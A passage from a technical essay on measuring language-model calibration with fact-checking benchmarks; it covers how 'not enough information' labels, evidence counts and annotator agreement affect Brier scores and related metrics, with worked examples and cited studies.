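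The line between "refuted" and NEI also varies between benchmarks. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedic claims generated by a language model, forbids a verdict of "refuted" when the evidence only fails to mention the claim. According to its appendix, a naive judge without that rule confuses silence with contradiction and inflates the share of claims judged false. AVeriTeC's guidelines do allow annotators to refute a claim from silence if the event would almost certainly have left a trace. Both rules are defensible, but the same claim can enter the Brier score as a 0 under AVeriTeC's rule and have no value to enter under LLMpedia's.

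### Claims without a single outcome

The claim that the Danube flows through ten countries and ends in the Caspian Sea is partly true, because the number of countries is right but the river ends in the Black Sea. PUBHEALTH, a dataset of health claims, has a "mixed" label for cases like this, and *Scientific Fact-Checking* found no other scientific dataset with such a label. Neither "mixed" nor "half true" means a probability of 50%, since a model with accurate geographical information should be nearly certain that the first half of the Danube claim is true and the second half is false. For calibration, a benchmark can either treat the claim as one false statement, for which a confidence near 0 is correct, or split it into two atomic claims labeled 1 and 0.

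Splitting a claim into parts does not help when the claim is accurate but misleading, because every part is true and the problem is what the speaker left out. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) points out that fact-checking organizations have no agreed scale for such claims. *Automated Fact Checking* (2018) describes the reasoning behind these organizations' graded verdicts as complex and sometimes inconsistent. Designers of a calibration test would have to distinguish beforehand between whether a claim is accurate and whether it would mislead a reader, and record a separate answer to each question.

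When sources conflict, the claim is usually still either true or false. Two newspapers may print different death tolls for the same flood, and at most one of them is exactly right. A "conflicting" label describes the sources but doesn't record whether the claim is true. Three-label benchmarks lack even that label. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) allowed its system to answer "conflicting evidence", but had to count that answer as NEI (not enough information) on FEVER. This groups claims that have plenty of evidence on both sides with claims that have none.

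### How likely, and on how much evidence

The probability that a claim is true is distinct from the amount of evidence behind that probability, which the economist Keynes called "weight" in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way it adds weight, giving "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Loosely speaking, probability depends on the difference between the favorable and unfavorable evidence, while weight depends on their sum.

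A classic illustration uses two urns, one with equal numbers of black and white balls and the other with unknown proportions of each. The chance of drawing a white ball is 50% for both urns, but the second figure reflects ignorance of the urn's contents rather than knowledge of them. Suppose someone draws ten balls from either urn, putting each one back, and all ten are white. The figure should stay at 50% for the first urn but rise to about 92% for the second, if every proportion was equally likely at the start.

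(Statisticians also use "weight of evidence" for something else, and Igoe and colleagues follow them. Their measure is how far a piece of evidence moves the odds. A finding that multiplies the odds by ten and another that divides them by ten cancel out on that measure, whereas both add to weight in the sense Keynes had in mind.)

Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* addresses how to measure weight, which it treats as the quantity of relevant evidence in an argument's premises. Measuring weight is harder than defining it because it is often unclear which of two sets of facts contains more evidence.

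Subjective logic, a system for reasoning with incomplete evidence, provides a way to write both quantities down. Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, describes an opinion about a claim by its belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, together with a base rate a, the probability that the claim would get in the absence of specific evidence. The probability of the claim is then

P = b + a × u

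so the base rate fills in where evidence is missing. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

In Jøsang's example, someone draws seven red balls and one black ball from an urn of unknown contents. Belief that the next ball will be red is 0.7, disbelief is 0.1 and uncertainty is 0.2. With a base rate of 50%, the probability of red is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. The other rows below apply the same formulas to invented cases.

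| Evidence for | Evidence against | Base rate | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 49 | 49 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% |

Three of these claims have a probability of 50% but very different amounts of evidence. Two of the claims have no evidence, but their probabilities are 50% and 1%.

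The verdict labels correspond to the extreme points of this system. In *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007), b = 1 is equivalent to "true", d = 1 to "false", and an opinion with neither belief nor disbelief is "vacuous", or empty of evidence. Ordinary probabilities are the opinions with no uncertainty. Labeling a claim supported, refuted or NEI moves it to whichever extreme seems nearest. Evenly balanced evidence, with b and d both at 0.5, has no label of its own, although *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) calls its difference from complete uncertainty fundamental. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) measures the two conditions separately, using "vacuity" for missing evidence and "dissonance" for conflicting evidence. AVeriTeC's fourth label covers some of the dissonance. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) turns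 each annotator's label into an opinion with its own uncertainty.

The formulas assume that pieces of evidence are alike and independent, which suits balls in an urn better than news reports. But the distinction between likelihood and sufficiency does not depend on the formulas, and it shows up in experiments. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with retrieved passages, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the passages contained enough information to answer. Its judgments matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases. When the passages were insufficient, the leading models of that period still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Sufficient passages can also lead to a wrong answer, because the passages themselves may be wrong.

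### Three ways to score NEI

To compute a Brier score from a three-label benchmark, an evaluator has to decide how to handle the NEI claims. They can drop them, count each as 0.5, or make NEI a third class for the model to predict.

Suppose half the NEI claims in a benchmark have a 10% chance of being true and the other half have a 90% chance. A cautious model gives 0.5 to all of them. An informed model gives each claim its correct probability, perhaps because it has read sources the annotators did not have.

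| Expected score on the NEI claims | Cautious model (0.5 throughout) | Informed model (0.1 or 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score against the truth | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Calibration error against the truth | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC against the truth | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Brier score, NEI dropped | no score | no score |
| Brier score, NEI counted as 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Calibration error, NEI counted as 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |

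The informed model scores far better when both models are judged against the truth. Both are calibrated, since half of all the NEI claims are true, but only the informed model gives likely claims a higher probability than unlikely ones.

Counting NEI as 0.5 reverses the ranking. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false, a model that gives it probability p has an expected squared error of ½p² + ½(1 − p)², which equals (p − 0.5)² + 0.25. Scoring the model against 0.5 gives (p − 0.5)², which differs only by the constant 0.25. The method therefore assumes that every NEI claim is equally likely to be true or false, and it penalizes a model whose probability reflects evidence the annotator didn't find. Replacing 0.5 with the actual share of NEI claims that are true would be fairer on average, but it would still treat the claims with a 10% chance of being true the same as those with a 90%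 chance.

Chen and colleagues in effect trained a model on three labels in place of probabilities. They took roughly 500,000 sentence pairs that had a label but no probability, and gave each pair the average probability for its class (0.93 for entailment, 0.43 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction). The model's predictions clustered around those three values, and their correlation with people's estimates on test pairs was 0.50. A model trained on only 55,517 individual estimates reached 0.63. Training on the class averages first and the individual estimates afterward gave 0.66, so the labels do carry information, but much less per pair than individual estimates.

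Dropping NEI claims avoids the false penalty but hides the difference between the models. A third of FEVER's test claims are NEI. If the two models do equally well on the rest, their reported scores are identical, even though the informed model's real advantage over the whole set is 0.16/3, or about 0.05. Dropping these claims also hides overconfidence. A model that gave 100% to every NEI claim in the example would score 0.50 on them against the truth, twice as bad as the cautious model, but the results would not show it. The remaining claims mostly have decisive evidence, so a good model should give them probabilities close to 0% or 100%. They therefore provide little test of whether the claims it rates at 60% are true 60% of the time.

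With NEI as a third class, the model gives three probabilities that add up to 1. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) sets out the matching Brier score, which squares the error for each class and adds up the results. It still rewards accurate probabilities, but of what the annotator will decide, so it measures how well a model knows what is in Wikipedia and how annotators behave. Both models in the example would tie with perfect scores by putting 100% on NEI. A model that is 90% sure when a village school opened has to predict that Wikipedia does not give the date, and the 90% appears nowhere in its answer.

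One might hope to recover the probability of truth by setting the NEI share aside and rescaling the other two. That gives the chance of "supported" if the annotator reaches a verdict, which an NEI label cannot test. It can also be well off the mark. Porcedda studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When Jev had to choose between "true" and "false", its probabilities were off by 24 points on average, compared with 8 points when it rated a statement directly. The pattern of errors looked as though Jev had removed an "uncertain" share and rescaled what was left. In Porcedda's worked example the shares are 0.400 true, 0.233 false and 0.367 uncertain. Rescaling gives 0.400/0.633, or 0.632, where the corrected probability is 0.400. (The "uncertain" share is inferred from a fitted curve, so this is a plausible account of Jev and not a direct observation.)

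Another shortcut is to measure only the model's confidence in its top verdict. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* shows that with three or more classes, this can favor a model that misreports its probabilities. A model that correctly gives the most likely verdict a 50% chance can have a larger expected error than one that rates all three verdicts equally likely, because outcomes with a 50% chance vary more in a finite sample than outcomes with a 33% chance.

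The third class also depends on what evidence researchers attach to NEI claims, since there is often none to attach. Qiu and colleagues trained models on scientific claims whose NEI examples had a placeholder where the evidence would be. On new examples with the placeholder, the models got a perfect F1 score of 1.000 for NEI (F1 combines how many NEI claims a model finds with how often its NEI verdicts are right). On NEI claims with related but inadequate passages, they scored 0.000 in all fifteen training runs across three types of model, because they had learned to recognize the placeholder. On 54 of these harder cases, which people had confirmed as NEI, the placeholder-trained model gave NEI an average probability of 1.3%, while a model trained on a balanced mixture of NEI examples recognized 92% of them. A good NEI score therefore means little unless researchers report how they built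 the NEI examples.

### When the system is the one that is unsure

A system can also return a verdict like NEI when the benchmark has no such label. Yang's test used 95 claims, 57 labeled true and 38 labeled false. The system could also answer "uncertain", and it did so for three of the true claims and three of the false ones.

Those six claims account for the whole difference between the system's selective accuracy of 97.8% and its overall accuracy of 91.6%. Yang entered each in the Brier score as 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. The six are only 6% of the claims, but they contribute 6 × 0.25/95, or 0.0158, of the total score of 0.0385, which is 41%. The other 89 average about 0.024 each. The same underlying model, made to answer everything after a web search, scored 0.0213 on all 95 claims, so the refusals account for much, but not all, of the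 gap between the two systems.

Here 0.5 stands in for a forecast that the system did not give. It fits the six claims as a group, since half were true. But the label "uncertain" doesn't show whether the system would have given 90% for the true claims and 10% for the false ones, in which case the six would have added only 0.0006.

Yang defends the refusals as a safety measure that prevents firm verdicts based on weak evidence. Five of the six refused claims did rest on web pages, news or forums, which the system ranks below academic papers and official documents, but so did most of the claims it answered. Even with the refusals, the system made two mistakes, as many as the version that had to answer every claim.

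A refusal also doesn't always mean that the evidence was weak. Pavlíček and colleagues ran a small open model on 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, and made the annotators' evidence easy to find. The system answered NEI to 34 claims that the benchmarks labeled supported or refuted, and in 33 of those cases it had the complete evidence. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33. It reached a verdict on the other 18, but automatic rules replaced that verdict with NEI. One rule kept a verdict only if the model had rated at least one passage as matching it with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Replacing NEI with a probability of 0.5 for those 18 claims would record a doubt that the model had not expressed.

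Letting models express uncertainty also changes their scores. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) asked three models to grade how strongly sets of research papers supported 96 conclusions. The human grades were all "moderate" or "weak". When the models could also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", their average F1 score fell from 0.53 to 0.22, because those answers could never match a human grade. Counting both answers as "weak" afterward raised Claude Sonnet's score to as high as 0.65, above the 0.56 it got with two options, but GPT-4o and Gemini Flash ended slightly below their two-option scores. The models were grading evidence, not truth, but the results show how much a score can depend on how the scorer counts hedged answers.

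### The case for three labels

An editor must publish a claim, correct it or have someone look into it, and three verdicts match those choices well. In Porcedda's example, acting wrongly costs 100 and having someone look into the claim costs 45. If the claim has probability p of being true, acting as if it is true costs 100 × (1 − p) on average and acting as if it is false costs 100 × p, so having someone look into it is cheapest only when p is between 45% and 55%. If looking into it cost 10, the range would be 10% to 90%. Once the costs are fixed, the editor only needs to know which of the three ranges p falls in.

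Errors do more harm in some uses than in others, so a medical publisher should investigate many claims that a quiz writer can safely use. Both can derive their own verdicts from a probability, but they can't recover the probability from each other's verdicts.

Labels are also easier than probabilities for people to give and check. An annotator can justify a label of "refuted" by citing the sentence that refutes the claim, but can't cite one to show that a claim is 83% likely. Chen and colleagues collected a second set of probabilities from the same pool of raters, giving each person only pairs they had not seen before. The correlation between the two sets was 0.70, well short of agreement.

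A separate verdict for missing evidence also lets developers see when a system abstains. They can count the abstentions, calculate the system's coverage and ask people to review those claims. If the system returned only probabilities, it might abstain by answering 50%, and nobody could distinguish those answers from well-founded judgments that a question is evenly balanced.

The strongest argument for NEI is that it records missing evidence, which a probability leaves out. Suppose the editor has two claims at 50%. One is that a fair coin will land heads tomorrow, and the other is about a local contract that nobody has looked into. She should send a reporter to investigate the contract, because more evidence could settle that claim today but not the coin toss. The probabilities alone give her no reason to choose one over the other. NEI is a cruder measure of missing evidence than Jøsang's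 u, but annotators already record it.

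## Does the number of sources show how hard a claim is to verify?

An NEI label means that a checker did not find enough evidence, but it doesn't show how hard the checker looked. For claims that did get a verdict, many benchmarks attach sentences, pages, questions or search results, which give a rough record of the work involved. Researchers could use a measure of difficulty to test whether a model's confidence is as reliable on hard claims as on easy ones. The number of attached items mostly doesn't provide one, because a claim can have many sources either because it needs a lot of evidence or because a lot of evidence is available.

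### What the benchmarks count

For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues report that annotators marked more than one sentence as suitable evidence for 31.75% of claims, but that only 16.82% of claims need several sentences combined. A single sentence would therefore have been enough for nearly half of the claims with several marked sentences. In 12.15% of all claims, the combined sentences come from several pages. For example, one claim says that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. One page places the riots in Los Angeles County and another gives that county's rank, so verifying the claim requires both pages.

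In *HoVer*, Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) set out to make claims that need more evidence. Each of the roughly 26,000 claims requires two, three or four Wikipedia articles, which are counted as hops. Workers started from a two-article claim and replaced a name in it with a description taken from another article. For example, one claim is that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion in a NASCAR series. The three-article version replaces his name with a description, the rookie of the year in the 1997 CART season, so a checker first has to find out who that was.

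In AVeriTeC the unit is the question, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues report an average of 2.6 questions per claim and 1.07 answers per question. About 4% of the questions have no answer. Such counts depend partly on the instructions and on who writes the questions. For *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) asked workers for two to five questions per claim and received about three on average. When different people wrote questions for the same claim, only about half of the questions were close matches.

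In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) checked 661 claims from 94 ChatGPT answers. Under their guidelines, annotators were to collect five pieces of evidence per claim, or fewer if those were enough, or more if the topic was controversial. Annotators were also to record whether each piece was sufficient by itself, which most source counts leave out. In practice, a search program supplied the evidence, and the final dataset has exactly five passages for every claim, however easy or obscure.

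How the annotators used those passages is a better guide to difficulty than the number of sources. They could settle 439 of the claims from the passages supplied, but had to search by hand to check the other 222. Both groups have the same number of sources per claim. However, the 439 claims had 840 passages that fully supported or refuted them, or about two each, while the 222 claims had only 17, or about one for every 13 claims.

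### Links in a chain

When a claim needs several sources, they work like links in a chain, and the argument fails if any one of them fails. The probability that three links A, B and C all hold is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

If a claim depends on three links, each 90% likely to be right, and the links fail independently, the claim has a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. But links can fail together. If all three come from one careless author, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the claim's probability could be as high as 90%. If no two of them ever fail together, it is 70%.

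A claim that depends on several facts can still be likely to be true. Most of the facts in a HoVer claim are simple ones, such as who won an award, and if each is 99% likely to be correct, the chance that four are all correct is still about 96%. The number of facts is therefore little help in deciding how confident a model should be unless the model also knows how likely each one is to be correct.

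Refuting a chain takes less work than confirming it, because one false link is enough. If the riots had taken place in another state, a checker wouldn't need to look up the population of Los Angeles County. Suppose a checker tests three links in order, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, and stops at the first false one. Every true claim takes three checks, but false claims take 1.9 on average. A benchmark that counts the evidence a checker used would therefore give refuted claims lower counts on average, and a model could learn to predict the verdict from the count.

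Disproving one step in the evidence refutes a claim only if the claim depends on that step. Jiang and colleagues give the example "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director", paired with evidence about a Bale film whose director, Christopher Nolan, is English. That evidence rules out one film, but Bale could have made another that year, and he did make *The Fighter*, directed by the American David O. Russell. Annotators found it hard to separate such cases from real refutations, so HoVer combines refuted claims and claims with not enough information (NEI) under the label "not supported".

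### Corroboration

When several sources each support a claim on their own, they corroborate it, and a larger number should raise confidence. For the FEVER claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert annotator with no suggested time limit marked 34 additional sentences as evidence, most of them from lists of his films. If more sources meant a harder claim, this would be one of the hardest in the dataset, but it must be one of the easiest.

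Bayes' rule shows how much each source adds. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

odds after = odds before × P(source affirms the claim, if true) / P(source affirms the claim, if false)

Suppose a source is four times as likely to affirm a true claim as a false one. If the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 1, one source affirming it raises them to 4 to 1, two to 16 to 1, and three to 64 to 1. These odds correspond to probabilities of 80%, 94% and 98.5%.

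Multiplying by four each time is valid only if the sources are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, what one source says doesn't help us predict what another will say. A website that copies the first source will affirm the claim whether it is true or false, so its ratio is 1 and belief stays at 80% however many copies appear.

| Number of sources | Links in a chain, each 90% secure | Independent corroboration | Copies of the first source |
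|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 94% | 80% |
| 3 | 73% | 98.5% | 80% |

The same three sources can therefore justify a confidence of 73%, 80% or 98.5%. The result also depends on the starting confidence. Only about 15% of the supported or refuted claims in AVerImaTeC are supported, and one, two and three independent sources raise confidence from that 15% to 41%, 74% and 92%, respectively.

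Real sources are rarely fully independent, and they also disagree. When evidence conflicts, Wang and colleagues instruct annotators to weigh the reliability of the sources and the number on each side. This is sensible if the sources are independent, but if several sources copy the same error, each copy counts as separate evidence.

Adding sources can also make verdicts less accurate. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, gave five language models evidence from Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google, first separately and then merged. On AVeriTeC, merging raised the accuracy of the largest model, Llama 405B, from 44% with Google alone to 57%. On LIAR's political claims, it lowered that model's accuracy from 42% to 32%, and the other four models lost about nine to twelve points. Accuracy probably fell because most of the added passages were irrelevant, since medical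 abstracts contain little about most political claims.

A related problem with spot checks is that the same number of checks provides weaker evidence when more claims are left unchecked. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) considers a reader who checks a few randomly chosen claims in a text and finds nothing wrong. The text either has no errors or has a fixed number of them, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. If an unreliable text has ten claims, two of them false, the chance that five checks miss both is 22%. A clean result is therefore 4.5 times as likely (1/0.22) for a reliable text, which raises the probability that the text is reliable from 50% to 82%. With 80 claims, two of them false, five checks miss both errors 88% of the time, and a clean result raises the probability only to 53%. To reach 80%, the reader must check 5 claims out of 10 but 40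 out of 80.

### What makes a claim hard

*The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2021) identifies five causes of difficulty in claims checked by PolitiFact.

Some claims are ambiguous. A Florida politician said that "Midtown" crime had risen by 30% in the last quarter, and a search returned pages about Manhattan. Even knowing that he meant Florida leaves several cities to choose from, and "last quarter" needs a date. (LIAR-New, a later dataset of PolitiFact claims, includes ratings of whether each claim can be assessed at all.)

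Search engines may also rank useful evidence too low. On average, fewer than 10% of the web domains that PolitiFact cited appeared in Bing's top 50 results. The Congressional Budget Office's site was PolitiFact's twelfth most cited domain but ranked 1,196th among Bing's results.

Sometimes a program can find evidence but cannot read it. In a sample of 400 of PolitiFact's sources, 41% posed problems such as paywalls, tables, video or links that led only indirectly to the evidence. A program may also find readable evidence that is hard to trust. For example, a commentator claimed that premeditation in cases like the murder trial of Oscar Pistorius can form in an instant. The best search results were a television transcript and a reader's comment about American law, although the trial was in South Africa.

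The last cause is difficult inference. One senator claimed that a proposed tax break would benefit fewer Wisconsin families than there are US senators. The search found no source that discussed both the families and the tax break, so a checker had to combine several. For a claim that 300,000 slaveholders had fought in the Union army, PolitiFact eventually consulted historians.

The number of required sources reflects part of this last cause and almost nothing of the other four. A 500-page government report and a headline each count as one source. The count excludes the useless results a checker read first, and it treats a court ruling and an anonymous comment alike. If a claim is ambiguous, a checker can find many sources for the wrong reading.

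The number of sources also doesn't measure work that turns up no evidence. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) points out that fact-checkers often need effort just to find out whether a claim can be checked, and that some governments don't publish reliable statistics.

Singh and colleagues suggest that a prediction of a claim's difficulty could complement a model's confidence. Models probably make more errors on difficult claims, and neural networks' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so a separate difficulty score might add information. Their paper is an opinion piece, and they did not build such a predictor, but the idea is easy to test. If a model gives a set of claims 80% confidence, and 90% of the easy ones but 60% of the hard ones turn out to be true, a difficulty score would improve the model's confidence. If 80% of each group turn out to be true,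 the model has already taken difficulty into account.

### How long people take

Time looks like a more direct measure of effort than the number of sources, but it also depends on the person, so a long check may mean either a hard claim or a careful checker. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, paid online workers with a search engine took 8.8 minutes per claim on average, while graduate student volunteers took about twice as long and were more accurate. Professional fact-checkers need between 15 minutes and a day, according to earlier research that Fan and colleagues cite.

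How long a claim takes to check also depends on the tools used. *Scrutinizer* (2020) describes software that helps people check statistical claims against databases. It measures a claim's complexity by counting the elements in the database query that settles it, such as values, operations and constants. For claims of equal complexity, people using the software took less than half as long on average as people working by hand. They even checked claims with 11 elements faster than people working by hand checked claims with 6. A benchmark's measure of complexity could therefore be sound and still be a poor predictor of how long a check will take with next year's tools.

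Unfinished checks also make effort harder to measure. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked articles containing data, in sessions that averaged 24 minutes and six verdicts. They investigated 156 claims but submitted only 133 verdicts, of which 15 were "unverifiable". Measuring effort from only the 118 claims that people settled would leave out many of the claims that gave them the most trouble.

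The FEVER and AVeriTeC guidelines also limited annotators to only minutes per claim, so some claims in both datasets that take a lot of work to verify are probably labeled NEI instead of having a high source count.

### When a claim needs more sentences

Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, come closest to measuring how the work grows with the evidence required. They gave models a claim and a list of sentences, and asked them to put the sentences in an order that would let a reader stop as early as possible. The score for each claim is

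1 / (sentences read − fewest sentences needed + 1)

A perfect order scores 1. An order that makes the reader read three sentences when two would have been enough scores 0.5. The test used 1,000 claims from FEVER, HoVer and WiCE, leaving out FEVER's "not enough info" (NEI) claims.

The best average score was 0.94 for claims that needed one sentence of evidence, 0.73 for those that needed two and 0.52 for those that needed three or more. So the models were much worse at ranking all the necessary evidence at the top when there was more of it. This doesn't show that they would judge claims that need more evidence less accurately or with less justified confidence, because the score measures only unnecessary reading.

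Part of the drop also comes from how the task is set up. FEVER claims, which mostly need one sentence of evidence, came with about 13 candidate sentences on average, while HoVer claims came with 34. A reader going through them in random order would need seven sentences on average to find the one useful sentence out of 13, but about 26 to find all three useful sentences out of 34. FEVER claims also had about two alternative sets of sufficient evidence on average, while HoVer claims had only one. The top scores came from GPT-4o and Qwen3, which are now old models. In a smaller comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 across all claims and GPT-4o scored 0.83, so current models may well do better on the longer claims.

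Alt and colleagues also had five students check 100 claims. With GPT-4o's ranking, the students read 2.48 sentences per claim where 1.88 would have been enough, and 94% of their verdicts were correct. When a model chose a fixed set of sentences for them, only 74% were correct. The share of claims they could not decide rose from 5% to 23%, while wrong verdicts rose only from 1% to 3%. The students generally noticed when they lacked part of the evidence, and a well-calibrated model should likewise express uncertainty in such cases.

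### Should confidence fall as effort rises?

There is no general reason why the number of sources should show how hard a claim is to verify. Proving by hand that the King James Bible uses the word "the" more than ten thousand times would take days, yet anyone who has read a few pages can be almost certain of it. One match report would settle who won the coin toss before a particular football match, but a model with no access to the report should assign a 50% probability to the claim that a particular team won it.

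A model's confidence in a claim depends on what it learned in training, not on how much work someone else would have to do to show that the claim is true. The training data may have stated the conclusion directly, while a checker has to rebuild the chain of evidence behind it.

In HoVer, added hops made evidence much harder to find but only slightly harder to judge, if at all. A simple search program found all the necessary articles among its first 100 results for 80% of supported claims with two hops, 39% with three and 16% with four. When Jiang and colleagues supplied the right evidence, a small language model called BERT judged 80%, 84% and 79% of claims correctly. People scored 93%, 88% and 87%, though on only 100 claims, so those differences may be chance. A model that already has the evidence should therefore lose little confidence as the hops increase, but one working from memory may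 have good reason to lose more.

In real data, a model's confidence may also fall as the effort needed to check a claim rises, but for reasons unrelated to that effort. HoVer's two-hop claims average 19 words and punctuation marks, and its four-hop claims average 32, so the four-hop claims contain more details that could be wrong. In Factcheck-Bench, 34% of the claims that needed a manual search were false, compared with about 19% of the rest. Lower confidence in the claims that needed a manual search would therefore be justified, even if it didn't reflect how hard they were to check.

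### A fair test

Researchers would need to measure calibration and discrimination separately at each level of effort to find out whether a model handles laborious claims well. Pooled results can hide poor calibration and poor discrimination. For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 easy claims, 80 of them true, and 100 laborious ones, 40 of them true. Model A gives 80% to every easy claim and 40% to every laborious one, while Model B gives 60% to every claim. In the pooled results, Model A appears to have some ability to tell true claims from false ones, but it has none within either group. Model B appears well calibrated, but its 60% is too low for the easy claims and too high for the laborious ones.

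| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all claims together | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error, within each level | 0 | 0.20 |
| AUROC, all claims together | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| AUROC, within each level | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Model B looks perfectly calibrated overall because its confidence is 20 points too low on claims that are easy to verify and 20 points too high on laborious ones. Model A's confidence separates true claims from false ones overall only because it tracks which claims are laborious. Within either group, it does no better than guessing.

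Researchers should base the effort levels on the work of human checkers and set them before seeing the model's answers. Counting the sources a claim requires is better than counting the sources someone found, and timing several checkers using the same tools would be better still. Claims that nobody could settle can't be scored for calibration, but researchers should report how many there were at each level.

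The share of true claims should also be the same at every level. In HoVer's training set, 72% of two-hop claims are supported, compared with 54% of three-hop and 41% of four-hop claims, so a model trained on it could learn to distrust long claims without checking anything. The development set is much closer to balance, at 46%, 53% and 49%. Researchers can get the same effect elsewhere by sampling claims so that half are true at each level, and telling the model that they have done so. Its average confidence should then be about 50% at every level, and Model A's trick would no longer work. (Without being told, a model that had correctly learned that most easy claims are true would look too confident.)

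Topic is harder to hold fixed, because claims that take more work to check tend to be about obscure subjects. Many of the Factcheck-Bench claims that needed a manual search concerned specialist knowledge, or facts little known outside one country or company. If a model did badly on them, the cause could be that the subject is obscure, not that the claims take more work to check. Researchers could match claims by subject and by how often the people and places in them appear online, but this would leave fewer claims. Even without matching, splitting the 222 claims into five groups by confidence leaves about 44 in each, so chance alone can move the share of true claims in a group by about 12 percentage points either way.

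HoVer's construction offers a way around this problem, because many of its longer claims are rewritten versions of shorter ones. The two-hop claim about Patrick Carpentier and the three-hop claim about the 1997 rookie of the year concern the same driver and the same car, and are either both true or both false. Suppose a model assigns 95% to the shorter version and 99% to the separate claim that Carpentier was that rookie. By the chain formula, if it treats those two claims as independent, it should assign about 94% to the longer version. If it assigns 70% instead, its confidence is about 24 points lower than its other two answers justify.

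## How far can the labels be trusted as ground truth?

A calibration test can't distinguish labeling errors from model errors. If an annotator marks a true claim as refuted, a model that gave the claim a 99% probability of being true gets the same penalty as one that was confidently wrong. A few such errors have little effect on measured calibration at mid-range probabilities but a large effect near 100%, where strong models put many of their answers.

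### How often annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which compares how often annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If annotators agree on a share A of claims and would agree on a share C by chance, then

kappa = (A − C)/(1 − C)

For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 claims and measured agreement at a kappa of 0.684. With the mix of labels in FEVER's training set, that means two annotators give the same verdict about 81% of the time. They compare their kappa with 0.7 for an earlier inference dataset, whose annotators were given the evidence rather than having to find it.

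The researchers got a better result when they checked 227 labeled claims themselves. They judged 91.2% correct in every respect. About 3% had a fault in the claim itself, and most of the other problem cases had the right verdict but too little evidence to justify it. Only four claims, or 1.8%, had the wrong verdict. (With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4.5%.)

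If annotators made mistakes independently, 81% agreement would mean each was wrong about 10% of the time, far more than 1.8%. NEI labels probably explain much of the gap. Ordinary annotators found only 72% of the evidence sentences that experts with no suggested time limit found. One annotator may find the page that settles a claim while another gives up after three minutes and marks it NEI, and a reviewer who also misses the page will accept the NEI label. Disagreements like this affect which claims enter a calibration test, but they don't turn a supported claim into a refuted one.

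Schlichtkrull and colleagues report two kappas for AVeriTeC, 0.619 and 0.503, from one experiment in which new annotators rechecked 100 claims. Both correspond to agreement on about 71 claims. The higher one assumes 25% chance agreement because there are four labels. The lower one, Fleiss' kappa, estimates chance agreement from how often annotators used each label. Most AVeriTeC claims are refuted, so people guessing at those frequencies would agree about 43% of the time, which makes 71% a smaller improvement over chance. FEVER's 0.684 is also a Fleiss kappa, so the comparable figure is 0.503. The new annotators differed on more than a quarter of the 100 claims, even though an earlier process had already removed claims with persistent disagreements.

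### Looking for wrong labels

Kappa doesn't show which labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong labels in 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including HoVer. Each item pairs a statement with a document, and the label records whether the document supports the statement.

Four language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave a verdict and a reason for every item. At least one model disagreed with the label on about 40% of the items. Language-model judges then screened the reasons for completeness, logic and faithfulness, which left 344 items. Two of the researchers inspected each of these, taking about four minutes per item.

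The inspectors concluded that the label was wrong for 117 items (6.7% of the full set), that 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous, and that the model was wrong for only 68. So when a model contradicted a label and its reasoning passed the screening, the label was wrong more often than the model. The ambiguous items included statements with two readings and documents that suggested a fact without stating it. In some, the document gave 1,000.3 and the statement gave 1,000. One news item depended on whether the reader knew that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. The inspectors agreed on only 52% of items at first and had to review many of the rest.

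Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed how models ranked. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

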